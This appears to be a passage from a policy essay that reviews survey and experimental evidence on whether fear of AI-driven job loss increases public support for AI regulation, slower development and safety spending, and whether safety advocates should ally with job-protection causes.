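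In Menon and Zhang's experiment, people who read any of the forecasts were modestly more worried about unemployment from technology. When each date was analyzed separately, only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. Support for retraining, a universal basic income and other government responses hardly changed. This is decent evidence that forecasts alone will not create a backlash. It is weaker evidence about how people respond when they or a family member are laid off, since they experience a layoff directly but have to take a forecast on trust.

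Support for regulation responds a little more. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about how technology would affect either routine work or white-collar work. On average, the news raised support for regulation only modestly. But news about AI had a strong effect on people who knew more about technology, perhaps because they could more easily imagine AI doing their own jobs.

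The clearest evidence of demand for limits on technology comes from Spain. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, asked workers whether new technology would help or harm them at work, and what they thought of slowing it down, raising unemployment benefits and expanding social services. Most were optimistic about the technology. But support for slowing workplace technology was 28 percentage points higher among the most concerned workers than among the least concerned, after controlling for income, occupation and other traits. Concern had no detectable link with support for raising unemployment benefits or expanding social services.

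People who dislike new technology in general might give both answers, so Gallego and colleagues also ran an experiment. Before the policy questions, they asked some respondents three neutral questions about technology at work. They asked the others about trade, about an unrelated subject, or nothing extra. Only the technology group had reported how concerned they were, so the researchers trained a statistical model on that group to predict who else would be pessimistic. The technology questions raised support for slowing technology among predicted pessimists and had no effect on predicted optimists. They did not raise support for welfare in either group.

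Workers' fear of automation mattered more than their actual risk. People who did tasks that machines could easily take over were somewhat more supportive of slowing technology, but that link shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for that fear. How routine a person's occupation was made no difference. People who don't notice that AI threatens their jobs have no reason to demand a response.

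Researchers disagree about whether fear of automation raises demand for welfare. In *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Naked Capitalism, 2023), the economists Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh report that it leads workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. Workers also planned to join a union to protect their jobs, rather than learn new skills or switch occupation. Gallego and colleagues suggest that many workers at risk in Spain have middling incomes and may expect to pay more for redistribution than they would gain from it.

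Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) found that a majority of respondents in the United States and Germany saw automation as a major threat to overall employment, and a quarter were worried about their own prospects. Scientific information about the likely effects reduced these worries, but it raised demand for policies among some people and lowered it among others, depending on what they had believed about the future of work. An average effect near zero, like those in Zhang's experiments, can therefore hide opposite effects in different groups.

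Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, studied 1,041 working-age adults in Britain and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it did not feel more at risk and came away with a better opinion of the technology. But they also became more supportive of progressive social policy, perhaps because they could see what the software might do to other people's jobs.

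In the HarrisX poll, whose sponsor works on job skills, 67% of low-paid workers wanted the government to provide job training for AI, and 86% said they would take part if it were free, though free training appeals to almost anyone. In the experiments, neither Zhang's warnings nor her forecasts with Menon raised support for retraining. In the same HarrisX poll, 70% would stop the development of AI that could eliminate many jobs. That wording mentions a harm but no benefit, so the share overstates how many would accept real limits.

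In this research, the evidence that frightened workers might ask for limits on the technology is stronger than the evidence that they might ask for regulation, welfare or retraining. But the main evidence comes from one country before ChatGPT, and it concerns limits on machines in the workplace. Someone who wants to slow automation in her office might not want to stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model.

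### Job fears and catastrophe in the same people

A direct test of the two predictions would measure job insecurity and support for policies against catastrophe in the same people. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) offers a good measure of that support. Its survey separates support for slowing AI from support for bans, including a ban on developing AI smarter than humans and a global ban on data centres large enough to train it. If the backlash prediction is right, people who fear for their jobs should be more supportive of both slowing AI and the bans. If they support slowing AI but not the bans, their job fears are leading them to demand protection at work but not protection against catastrophe.

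*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) comes closer to connecting the two halves. Its survey asked Americans how worried they were about several effects of AI, including the threat to their own jobs, and whether they supported further AI development. The researchers combined eight concerns into one scale with a reliability of 0.87. That implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of answers, so people who worry about one effect of AI tend to worry about others. This fits the backlash prediction, but it doesn't refute crowding out, because some people worry more about everything.

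Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best evidence on trade-offs. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented plans for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The plans varied randomly and independently in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies set the rules, and whether regulation was national or international. This let the researchers measure each feature's effect on people's choices.

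People chose plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first. The preference was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally. It was weaker among an elite with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs. These results suggest that people will lean further towards safety if job losses make more of them feel affected by AI.

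When Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, however, support rose with income and education. It did not differ by occupation, which they take as a sign that concern about job displacement is widespread. The two results by income can both be right. Less well-off people are more often unsure about AI, and unsure people may choose the middle of a seven-point scale, which would lower the group's average. A choice between two plans has no middle option, and people who expect little benefit from AI lose little by giving up innovation. Safety in these plans concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and only its use in warfare is close to catastrophic risk.

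Pew's figures by age allow a rough check on whether concern about AI rises along with fear for jobs. The table compares August 2024 with June 2026.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
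| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Across four age groups, concern about AI in daily life rose more where the expectation of job losses rose more. Among adults under 30, who face the weak hiring that Kaymak describes, the expectation of job losses rose 12 points and concern rose 16. Four groups would fall in the same order on both measures by chance one time in 24. Pew's question covers daily life, not catastrophe, and the same news could explain both increases. The pattern may not extend to catastrophic risk, because YouGov's figures show that young adults' concern about extinction fell sharply between 2023 and 2026, while their job prospects got worse.

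### Which policies hard times would hurt

Safety measures differ in who pays for them and how soon, so a downturn would probably affect public support for some more than others. The table lists the most likely effects for four kinds of measure. These are inferences from evidence on climate policy, automation and AI, because there has not yet been a downturn caused by AI to test them against.

| Measure | Who pays | If people blame AI for job losses | If money is short for other reasons |
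|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and standards for developers | AI companies, and perhaps their customers later | Support holds or rises | Support holds, but priority falls |
| A slower pace of development | People who expect to gain from AI | Support rises | Little change, unless people hope AI will bring growth |
| Public spending on AI safety | Taxpayers | Support depends on how it competes with help for the unemployed | Support falls |
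| Limits that opponents say cost jobs or growth | Workers and firms that build and use AI | Opponents' argument loses force | Support falls most |

Support for rules on developers should hold up best, because a large majority already supports them and most households would never notice the cost. The risk is that legislators in a crisis may spend their time on unemployment benefits instead. Passing the rules while unemployment is low would reduce that risk, because an existing law needs less attention from voters than a bill does.

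Among safety measures, slower development gains support most directly from job fears. A call-centre worker who expects AI to replace him gains time if companies delay the next model. But a downturn could also make people want growth more. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in China and India had the weakest preference for safety over innovation, and suggest that both publics want growth from technology. If politicians persuade unemployed Americans that AI will bring back good jobs, support for a slower pace could drop.

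Spending on AI safety competes with other claims on the budget. A safety programme of $10 billion a year would cost about $58 for each American worker. If unemployment doubled to 8%, 6.9 million more people would be out of work, and paying each of them $8,000 in benefits would cost the government about $55 billion. Voters comparing the two sums might well want to cut the safety programme, although the savings would cover less than a fifth of the added benefits. Spending 1% of GDP, which Jones found justified in most of his scenarios, would cost a household with an income of $60,000 about $600 a year, and voters would be much less likely to accept that in a slump.

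Opponents can say that limits on data centres or on companies' computing power destroy jobs, just as they can say that a carbon tax destroys coal miners' jobs. The argument is weaker for AI because most Americans think that AI itself threatens jobs, so a limit on it can look like protection. Limits would still mean less work for electricians and builders. An unemployed electrician may care more about two years' work building a data centre than about jobs that AI might take from other people.

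### One programme or two

Advocates of AI safety could combine their cause with the protection of jobs. Safety standards already have broad support, so an alliance would add few supporters, but it could add voters who care enough to act. Few voters now make AI a top issue, and messages about jobs did best in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. The two goals also share many supporters, since AP-NORC's figures imply that at least 6 in 10 adults rated both human control of AI and the protection of workers as extremely or very important. Unions could organise the alliance if the workers Golin and Rauh studied carry out their plans to join them.

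Some measures would serve both safety and economic goals. A rule that companies give notice before releasing a much more capable model would let regulators test it for dangerous abilities and give employers and workers time to prepare. A slower pace of AI development would do the same.

Most job protection, however, does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Ordinary AI tools can replace a clerk, so a tax on software that does clerical work would not affect the most dangerous training runs, and safety tests would not save the clerk's job. A government under pressure from the alliance could offer retraining and higher benefits, which are familiar and popular, and drop the safety rules. Unions might accept that bargain because their members would have received most of what they wanted.

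Linking the causes would also tie AI safety to a disputed forecast about employment. If unemployment stays near 4%, opponents could say that people who were wrong about jobs are also wrong about extinction, although an error about one is little evidence of an error about the other. Arntz and colleagues found that scientific information reduced people's fears about automation, so support that rests on those fears could fall as people learn more. Richer people use AI at work and support regulation about as much as everyone else, but linking the causes could divide them because some may not want to pay for job guarantees.

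The case for combining economic and safety policy is therefore strongest for measures that slow or supervise the most capable systems, and weak for a single programme that also covers taxes, benefits and training. Legislators could put notice periods and safety tests in one bill, with unions among its supporters, and leave a tax on automation to another, so that the first bill could pass even if the tax failed.
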